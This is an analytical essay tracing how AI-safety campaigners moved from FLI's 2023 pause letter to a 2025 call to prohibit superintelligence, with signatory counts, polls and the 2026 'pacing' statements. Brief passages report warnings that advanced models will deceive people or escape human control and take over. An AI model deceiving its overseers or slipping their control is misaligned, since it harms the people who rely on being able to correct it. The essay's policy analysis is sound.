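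All these people accepted a narrower ban than the one Yudkowsky had proposed. He wanted to close the data centres, while theirs covered only a kind of system that did not yet exist. Some of the growth in support must reflect this smaller request. The couple who wrote for Continuations called it "a pause on the development of superintelligence" rather than a ban.

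## Which earlier signatories followed and which did not

The best-known scientists who signed the 2023 appeals also signed FLI's call for a prohibition in October 2025. The heads of the leading AI labs did not, and by September 2026 three company heads were backing a slowdown instead. For most other 2023 signatories, there is no public evidence either way.

### Matching the lists

The counts below cover 77 people who signed one or both of two statements in 2023. The first group is the 50 signatories whom the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) shows on the page for its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The second is the first 30 names on the pause letter, taken from an early copy, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), which puts the famous names at the top. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque are in both groups.

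Earlier signatories count as having followed if FLI or a news organisation named them as signatories of the October 2025 statement, or if they publicly supported prohibiting superintelligence in some other way. They count as not having signed if a news organisation reported their absence, or if FLI's tally of signatures at each company rules them out. Everyone else counts as unknown.

| Group | People | Followed | Did not sign | Unknown |
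|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on the page for the extinction sentence | 50 | 5 | 8 | 37 |
| At the top of the pause letter's list | 30 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Both groups, counting each person once | 77 | 10 | 9 | 58 |

The ten who followed are Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, Geoffrey Hinton, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris, and FLI's Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. The nine who did not sign are Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, and Tony Wu, a co-founder of Musk's xAI.

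The evidence does not show that about half of the earlier signatories followed, because journalists mention famous signatories and conspicuous absentees and ignore everyone in between. All nine absentees identified are founders or executives of AI companies, but this is partly because FLI counted signatures company by company and nobody seems to have done the same for professors or politicians. The early copy of the pause letter's list is also rough, since it includes the chief executive of Getty Images twice and pranksters were adding false names at about that time.

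People may be missing from a list for reasons other than opposition. FLI may not have reached them, or they may have disliked the wording or worried about how their employer would react. Tegmark wrote after the launch that someone at one of the top companies had told him they would sign if they did not fear the professional consequences.

The pause letter and the extinction sentence of 2023 shared more signatories than the quarrels of that spring suggest. At least 13 of the 30 people listed at the top of the pause letter also signed the extinction sentence, according to the longer list that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published that May. At least seven of the 50 signatories on CAIS's current page had signed the pause letter, including Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. For these people, signing the sentence did not mean retreating from the pause.

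The best-known people signed in these combinations:

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, Tristan Harris | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wozniak, Harari, Daron Acemoglu | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis, Legg | No | Yes | No |
| Musk | Yes | No | No |
| Bill Gates, Ilya Sutskever | No | Yes | Unknown |
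| Jaan Tallinn, Ian Hogarth | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Gary Marcus | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dan Hendrycks | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

### Different reasons for the same signature

Bengio still writes about superintelligence as something people might one day build. In FLI's press release, he said that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", researchers must first work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. These roughly match the statement's two conditions, and he seems to think people could meet them. Russell similarly described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures.

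Harari wrote that superintelligence would "likely break the very operating system of human civilization" and called it "completely unnecessary". He wants developers to build controllable tools that help people now. Someone with this view has little reason to hope the ban will ever end. Bengio and Harari could sign the same sentence because signing it didn't require them to share a view on how likely scientists and the public are to agree.

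Harris had the contest between the United States and China in mind when he wrote that neither side "wins" if it builds something vastly smarter than itself that it "demonstrably cannot control". FLI made the same argument against racing in its 2023 letter, which Harris also signed.

Hinton still worked for Google when the pause letter appeared. He signed the extinction sentence within weeks of leaving, and the prohibition statement more than two years later, so his first signature may owe as much to his new freedom to speak as to any change in his views. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed both, but he was still employed at OpenAI when he signed the extinction sentence. He had left by the time he signed the 2025 statement, which he called "basically common sense". He recalled OpenAI colleagues saying that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it be built.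 If that view was common inside the company, FLI's demand for public agreement targeted support that OpenAI's own staff thought it lacked.

Not all of the signatories who followed were lifelong academics. Zhang was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Mostaque ran Stability AI when he signed both texts of 2023, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute still listed him among the "AI company executives" who had signed.

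Other signatories further down the 2023 lists also followed. The musician Grimes and Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, had signed the extinction sentence. So had Andrea Miotti, then head of strategy at the AI company Conjecture. He counts as having followed because he founded ControlAI and has campaigned for a ban ever since.

Several of these people did not have to change their minds to sign the later statement. Bengio had said in 2023 that more ambitious proposals would have to come after the pause. Nate Soares, who signed the pause letter, already worked at MIRI, where colleagues wanted much more. Tegmark and Aguirre run the organisation that wrote both the letter and the statement. Signing the stronger text shows that a person was prepared to ask for more in public, but not what they had privately wanted all along.

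### The company leaders

Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers before the launch but did not expect them to sign. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, quotes him as saying he empathised with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom". He wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in, so an executive who signed would have been helping to stigmatise his own company's main project.

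Tegmark later explained that the 2025 statement was partly meant to divide people who worry about AI. He sees two camps among them. One wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually arguing that somebody will build it anyway and that it should be a responsible company or country. The other wants nobody to race. Both camps had signed the extinction sentence, and he wrote that a key goal of the 2025 statement was to make people aware of the difference.

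Lab leaders could sign the CAIS sentence on extinction, but FLI expected them to refuse its call for a ban. Their absence from the FLI statement is therefore poor evidence that they had become less worried since 2023. It is better evidence that they had never supported a ban, a question their CAIS signatures had left open.

Whether Suleyman followed is a matter of judgement. He signed the extinction sentence as head of the start-up Inflection and had since taken charge of Microsoft's AI business. Euronews (2025) reported his view that until people can prove unequivocally that superintelligence is safe, "we shouldn't be inventing it". That is arguably a stricter test than FLI's, because scientists can reach a consensus without proof. But he was describing how developers should behave, and did not ask a government to compel them. He counts here as not having followed because developers can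 abandon voluntary restraint, which a prohibition is meant to prevent.

Euronews noted that Altman was more enthusiastic and had said AGI could "elevate humanity". Musk said superintelligence was "happening in real time", according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*.

Musk was already founding an AI company when he signed the pause letter. Neither he nor Wozniak had signed the extinction statement when CAIS launched it (Fortune, 2023). Wozniak returned to sign the 2025 call for prohibition, but Musk did not. By then Musk had his own frontier lab, which would explain his absence, although he has given no reason.

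Very few employees below the leadership of these companies signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed by November 2025, none of them in leadership. It found no signatories at Meta or xAI. FLI's newsletter had mentioned Meta researchers among the signatories, and FLI doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps those researchers had left the company.

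Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only chief executive on the list from the companies FLI checked. His signature counts against the idea that competition makes it impossible for any executive to sign. But a company that trails the leaders gives up less by agreeing to a ban that applies to everyone, so his decision may not tell us much about what Altman or Amodei could have done.

Because employees were afraid to sign, Tegmark offered them a conditional pledge. An employee could write to him privately and promise to sign if some number of colleagues, say five or ten, did too, so nobody would have to go first. CAIS had faced a similar problem in 2023, but now people's jobs were at risk as well as their reputations.

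### The open cases

The positions of several prominent earlier signatories, including Gates and Sutskever, are unknown. Gates doubted in 2023 that a pause would solve anything, so he is unlikely to support a longer stop. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. He might consistently support a ban on unsafe superintelligence, though this could surprise his company's investors.

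The absence of Hendrycks's signature is more surprising, since he directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS covered FLI's statement favourably in its newsletter and wrote that it "builds on" earlier letters such as CAIS's own. Tegmark's view of the relationship was less friendly, since he wanted to separate people whom CAIS's statement had brought together.

Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, also co-founded FLI, so he is very unlikely to oppose its main campaign. Hogarth, a British investor, signed both texts in the spring of 2023 and then became chair of the British government's taskforce on AI models. Someone in that post can hardly sign a petition asking governments for something his own has refused. Marcus signed the pause letter and later harshly criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but a person can reject their argument and still want superintelligence banned.

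Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another of the 50, told the UN Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons" to protect humankind, and that finding some might take decades. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. The speech is a warning and doesn't call for a ban, though someone with that view could easily support one.

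The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a reason for signing the extinction sentence that had little to do with AI in particular. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time. Many of the 37 unknowns on CAIS's page may be people like him, who signed a general warning and have had no occasion to say more.

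### Converts and newcomers

Most of the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 had signed neither of the 2023 texts. This follows from the signature counts alone. By August 2026 the statement had more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, so even if everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, they would have made up less than a quarter of the total. The extinction sentence had only a few hundred signatories at its launch, too few to change the result much. Even when the statement had just 71,390 signatures, signatories of the pause letter could not have made up half of them.

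FLI's press release names 25 signatories, apart from FLI's own staff. Six of them had signed at least one of the 2023 texts: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Harari and the economist Acemoglu. The other 19 appear to be new.

The six are mostly scientists and scholars, while most of the newcomers come from politics, the armed forces, religion and entertainment. Tegmark told O'Brien that in the past it had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds". But the newcomers also included the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, both Nobel laureates, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who had warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

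Two of the newcomers, Mary Robinson and Stephen Fry, had signed the call for red lines a month earlier. In February 2024 The Elders, a group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, had joined FLI in an open letter about existential threats that listed "ungoverned AI" alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. FLI had been recruiting outside the field for some time before it asked the newcomers to support a ban.

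The prominent 2023 signatories who also signed the 2025 statement gave it much of its scientific authority but made up few of its signatures. Most of the people who signed in 2025 had not signed an earlier statement, so the growth in signatures cannot show that individuals hardened their views.

### The absentees and "pacing"

On 28 July 2026, after a serious security incident at OpenAI, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 533 of them from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By that Thursday it had 1,293, according to Notebookcheck.

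Several people missing from FLI's list signed this statement. They include Dario Amodei and Legg, two of the eight on CAIS's page who had not signed the prohibition, and the OpenAI co-founders Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. With the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, at least six of CAIS's 50 signed, compared with the five known to support a prohibition. No one is known to be in both groups, though the statement was not aimed mainly at professors like Bengio.

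The difference among ordinary employees is much larger. Fifteen people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed FLI's statement by November 2025, while more than a thousand at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the new one in a day. The milder request and, surely, the incident explain some of this. Signing was also safer, because people could do it anonymously and because four of Anthropic's co-founders had signed alongside Amodei, so employees there were agreeing with their boss. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, which suggests that the fear Tegmark had heard about was real.

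Most frontier lab employees did not sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes Andrew Trask's calculation that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on approximate staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz adds that a far larger share of the senior people signed, and that the only lab conspicuously missing was Musk's.

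The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction matters because the tools will take time to build. Some signatories went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios.

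The labs' own staff turned to the government because no company can credibly slow down alone, Fortune (2026) explains. The labs need a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down and to hold them all to the same rules at the same time. FLI's pause letter, published three years earlier, had not said how a pause would be verified.

Altman, who criticized FLI's pause letter in 2023, had also become more open to slowing AI development. In July 2026 he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. He also said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which FLI's letter had not done.

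On 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk backed it the same day. The title alone is stronger than the July request, in which employees asked only for the means to slow down. The essay also put Musk on the same side as two of his main competitors for the first time since he asked them to stop in 2023.

Company staff and executives that year used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing frontier development without banning any kind of system. Pacing differs most clearly from FLI's prohibition if nobody solves the safety problem. Superintelligence would stay illegal under the prohibition, whereas pacing would require somebody to keep choosing slow development while resisting companies and governments that want it to go faster. A single decision to speed up could undo years of restraint.

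In another respect, pacing is more demanding than FLI's prohibition. It could delay a training run that the prohibition would permit, because it applies to the whole frontier and not only to systems that reach a threshold. Pacing is therefore closer to the pause letter of March 2023 than to the statement of October 2025. Musk again holds roughly the position he held in March 2023, and Altman and Amodei now hold one that neither would sign that year.

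Agreement among three chief executives does not bind their companies, and the government was unwilling to give the help that the July signatories had requested. President Trump spoke against international control of AI at the UN ten days after the essay appeared. FLI also wanted more than pacing, and Aguirre's demands that month went much further. There was little sign of restraint at the frontier either, since METR estimated in November that the models of Amodei's own company were improving faster than before.

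## What drove the escalation

FLI asked for a six-month pause in March 2023 and for a prohibition in October 2025. The change has five main explanations: the labs ignored the request to pause, companies announced that they were building superintelligence, AI improved quickly, governments backed away from binding rules, and the public turned against the technology. Dates can rule out some of these explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect. So can evidence that a campaigner wanted a ban before the event that supposedly persuaded him.

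Aguirre, FLI's executive director, favoured prohibition before FLI publicly demanded it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argued that people should not build AGI or superintelligence. He had posted a first version of the essay in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter, and its subtitle already urged people to choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. Later events can help explain why FLI made prohibition its public demand, but not why Aguirre first favoured it.

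### The labs kept training

Campaigners turned from companies to governments soon after the six months ran out, as we would expect if the failure of voluntary restraint drove the change. None of the major companies had heeded the letter, as CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reported when the new statement came out. By March 2024, Aguirre was writing that safety would have to be imposed from outside.

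Max Tegmark, however, had never relied on the companies. On the day the pause would have ended, he said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. He already wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Albergotti asked whether a dangerous system would already exist by the time such an agency tested it. Tegmark answered with the example of deadly flu strains, which he said scientists may research only under careful government oversight. He was describing control before development, which FLI asked for two years later and which is one of the main differences between its two texts.

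The labs' behaviour also doesn't explain why FLI's new threshold left companies free to go far beyond GPT-4. Someone angry that companies had ignored a limit at GPT-4 would naturally ask governments to impose that limit.

David Krueger is a clearer case of disappointment, though more with official safety work than with the companies. He worked on mitigation himself and decided it was too weak. He suggested the one-sentence format of the 2023 extinction statement, then helped set up a British government institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has since called many of the methods in use "silly" and "BS". He founded an organisation, Evitable, to "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence".

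### Superintelligence as a company goal

FLI gave this reason in the preamble to its statement. The Future of Life Institute wrote there that many of the leading developers openly aim to build superintelligence within ten years. By then it had plenty of announcements to point to:

- In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had just left OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with no other planned product.
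- In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.
- On 5 January 2025, a date that VentureBeat (2025) confirms, Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. It was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".
- In June 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.
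- On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He told staff in a memo that developing superintelligence was "coming into sight", Fortune (2025) reported.
- On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter in which he said it was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", according to PPC Land.

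FLI published its statement less than three months after Zuckerberg's letter. Other campaigners named the same cause. Connor Leahy, who had signed the pause letter, told Canadian MPs that companies advertise superintelligence as their primary goal and that their researchers "go to parties and brag" about building it (openparliament.ca). *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI as saying that companies were "pouring billions of dollars" into reaching superintelligence as fast as possible. By 2025 FLI could quote the chief executives, whereas in 2023 it had to persuade readers that ordinary chatbots might lead to minds that replace people.

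But the goal was much older than these announcements. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international agency in a post about superintelligence, and argued that it would be difficult to stop anyone from creating it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control superintelligence. Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded to develop AGI. Yudkowsky, PauseAI and ControlAI had also called for various bans before 2025.

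The companies may have changed their vocabulary more than their plans. CBS News wrote that they were pursuing what some call superintelligence and others call AGI, and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* used the two terms interchangeably. Tegmark complained that Zuckerberg almost made superintelligence sound as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. In his July letter, Zuckerberg had presented glasses as one of the devices through which people would use superintelligence.

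The announcements therefore help explain why FLI organised its demand around the word "superintelligence", but they do little to explain why people wanted a ban. Another announcement followed two weeks after FLI published the statement, when Microsoft introduced its own superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman.

### Capabilities and forecasts

Signatories said that time was short. In the press release by Hardin, Yoshua Bengio warned that AI could "surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". Aguirre cited forecasters who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five, depending on the definition. Tegmark used scores from *A Definition of AGI*, a paper he co-wrote, which put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%.

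*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of 2025, was written as a story and published on 3 April. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, month by month, as it hands its research over to AI systems. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. They said the scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation. Bengio recommended reading it, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo signed FLI's statement six months later.

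There is at best mixed evidence that AGI forecasts were getting shorter in 2025, as they should have been if shorter forecasts drove the demand for prohibition. In September 2023 Tegmark cited predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that AGI would arrive in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of that. Late in 2025 he debated Dean Ball on a programme hosted by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, where the Metaculus estimate cited for AGI was 2033. The two figures may come from different questions that define AGI differently. Even so, a campaigner who followed Metaculus would have had no reason to think in 2025 that less time remained than he had supposed in 2023.

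Kokotajlo's own forecast was also moving later around the time he signed. He and his colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published their scenario, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI takes over the company's programming in 2027. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, was late 2029.

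The big drop in forecasts had happened earlier. Aguirre wrote that expert estimates had fallen over ten years from decades or centuries to single digits. Tegmark described such a shift in his 2023 interview, when FLI was still defending a six-month pause. In the debate with Ball, he said he was concerned "regardless of whether it happens in three years or ten". He worried that people were closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than how to control it. Rising capabilities could widen that gap without changing anybody's forecast, so capabilities may have mattered more than the forecast dates.

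Forecasts shortened sharply in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the programming milestone up to mid-2028, largely because of METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half he had previously assumed.

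In July the same group, the AI Futures Project, recommended a slower path in *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and reach superintelligence only in 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay would give society "more time to prepare". Even with this slowdown, the economy would change faster than ever before, with only 8% of Americans still in paid work by the mid-2030s.

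The plan sets a date for reaching superintelligence, while FLI's prohibition does not. The people who had thought hardest about forecasts that superintelligence would arrive soon recommended a long, supervised delay, although at least one of them had also signed the call for a ban. Fear that little time is left can explain why someone wants a restriction now, but not why they prefer a delay or a prohibition.

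The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. All of them now expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed down.

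Paul Christiano, who had long expected gradual progress, concluded that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is the clearest sign that forecasts can lead people to demand stricter measures, but his call came a year after FLI's statement, and many people remained sceptical of the new estimates.

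### Governments and binding rules

The policy reversals came close together. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on the largest AI models. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Three weeks later, at a Paris summit that the French hosts had renamed from "safety" to "action", Vice President JD Vance told leaders that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. In May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

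This sequence fits Aguirre well. In 2024 he was pleased that Biden had ordered developers to share their safety tests. Trump cancelled that order six weeks before Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*. In the essay, Aguirre complained about "near-zero government oversight" and wrote that the key missing ingredient was political and social will.

The new administration's policy reversals explain Tegmark's position less well. In September 2023, a month before Biden issued his order, Tegmark told Albergotti that the country had no AI rules at all and was "just totally the Wild West". His 2025 remark to Ball that the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence sounds like a reaction to the new administration, but for him the reversals restored a situation he had already protested.

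The retreat was also far from uniform. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws. European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August. Newsom signed a narrower safety law in September, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised that law and celebrated the superintelligence statement in the same newsletter. Trump did not order his administration to challenge state AI laws until December 2025, too late to have influenced FLI's statement.

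When the British government's promise of binding regulation stalled, parliamentarians at first asked it to keep that promise, a much milder request than a ban. When Friedman sought a response in December 2025, the responsible department said that AI was already regulated and that its position had not changed.

American politics probably influenced whom FLI recruited more than what it asked for. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News described the inclusion of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement while his staff were trying to loosen limits on AI. An organisation with little hope of persuading officials has good reason to approach their voters. The attempt to block state AI laws may have made this easier, since it divided Republicans and Bannon had campaigned against it.

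### What the public already thought

Public opinion could have caused the change only if it moved between 2023 and 2025. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Two other comparisons are looser because they match 2023 YouGov polls with FLI's own 2025 questions on the same subjects. In April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That September, in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, it asked whether regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

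| Share of American adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Support some kind of pause (YouGov, then FLI) | – | 69% | – | 64% |
| Want to prevent superintelligence, at least until it is safe (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, then FLI) | – | 63% | – | 64% |

Pew found a large increase in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, and none in the next two years. The other two rows can't support precise comparisons, because FLI asked about an open-ended pause and combined two different answers to get its 64% for superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute and FLI also both favour regulation and chose their own wording. But neither row shows any sign that Americans' support for restrictions grew between the pause letter and the call for a prohibition.

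Tegmark said in September 2023 that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter". Pew's figures are consistent with that, but they don't show that the letter caused the change, because ChatGPT was spreading during the same months. YouGov's result also came so soon after the letter that most supporters of a pause were probably inclined to want one before FLI suggested it.

Public opinion therefore made a demand for prohibition possible but did not determine when it came, because FLI could have claimed majority support for preventing superintelligence in the autumn of 2023. However, none of these questions measures how much people care, and people may have come to care more even though the percentages did not change. FLI's newsletter cited another poll from the autumn of 2025, in which nearly 70% of voters, Republicans included, called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important.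 That result would have mattered to a campaign looking for conservative allies.

### What the organisers chose

All five explanations concern circumstances that every campaigner shared, but campaigners responded to them very differently. On the same day in March 2023, FLI asked for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky for an indefinite shutdown. In the autumn of 2025, facing the same companies, forecasts and governments, one group of organisers asked for red lines that diplomats would define and another asked for a prohibition. Shared circumstances can't explain these differences, so much of the wording of the demands must come from the organisers' own aims and tactics.

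Tegmark's debate with Ball is the best evidence of how much wording contributed to the escalation. Ball objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would catch useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law did not need to define superintelligence. Instead, companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

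Ball observed that Tegmark's proposal was a licensing regime and not a ban. Tegmark more or less agreed, saying that he had taken the idea from the way governments treat other technologies. The proposal was also very close to what he had told Albergotti he wanted two years earlier. In Tegmark's case, then, a good part of the apparent escalation was a change in how FLI presented the demand, since its public text became a prohibition while he still wanted an FDA for AI.

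FLI had good tactical reasons for the new presentation. Tegmark told Ball that many people he had spoken to in Congress thought the only choice was between more AI and less. A ban on superintelligence let FLI offer a different choice, in which companies would keep building tools that people can control. Several signatories drew the same contrast. Johnnie Moore wanted "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted tools for medicine and national security, and Stephen Fry thought there was "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the benefits of AI. None of them would have been an obvious recruit for a campaign to stop the next version of ChatGPT. The narrower target let FLI drop the end date and still gain signatures.

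### Reasons given and reasons inferred

Signatories and campaigners cited the companies' declared goal, the shortage of time, the lack of binding rules and the lack of any known method of control. Miotti added corporate lobbying. Outsiders offered other explanations. The Associated Press inferred that FLI was courting Trump's supporters, and Reuters, according to Asia Business Daily, read the conservative signatures as a sign of growing anxiety about AI on the right. These explanations could both be true, since FLI may have sought out conservatives who were already worried.

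The signatories' stated reasons also deserve some caution. In the comments that FLI published, Moore and Yuval Noah Harari each called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Fry made the same point. Aguirre had been making that argument since 2024. Moore, an evangelical leader, and Harari, a secular historian, might have chosen the same phrase by chance, but FLI may have supplied it or picked comments that matched its message. Either way, the comments are better evidence of FLI's case for the ban than of what moved each signatory.

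FLI's dated drafts would show whether its staff chose the word "superintelligence" before Altman's post of January 2025. If they did, his announcement and Zuckerberg's could at most have affected the timing. FLI's correspondence with the people it invited would show whether Bannon and the religious leaders approached FLI or FLI approached them, and whether anyone refused an earlier version that also covered AGI.

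Interviews could separate the remaining explanations. Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, but nobody seems to have done the same in 2025. A researcher could ask the same people, including those who did not sign again, what they expected AI to do, and by when, at the time of each text. If those who signed both texts had shortened their forecasts and those who signed only the first had not, the case that changing forecasts drove the escalation would be much stronger.

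Researchers could test the effect of the wording by randomly assigning people to read a statement calling for a pause on the next model, a ban on AGI or a ban on superintelligence, with or without the sentence about the companies' goal, and counting how many in each group would sign. If changing the threshold had a large effect and including the sentence had a small one, that would suggest the coalition grew because of the organisers' choices rather than the companies' declarations.
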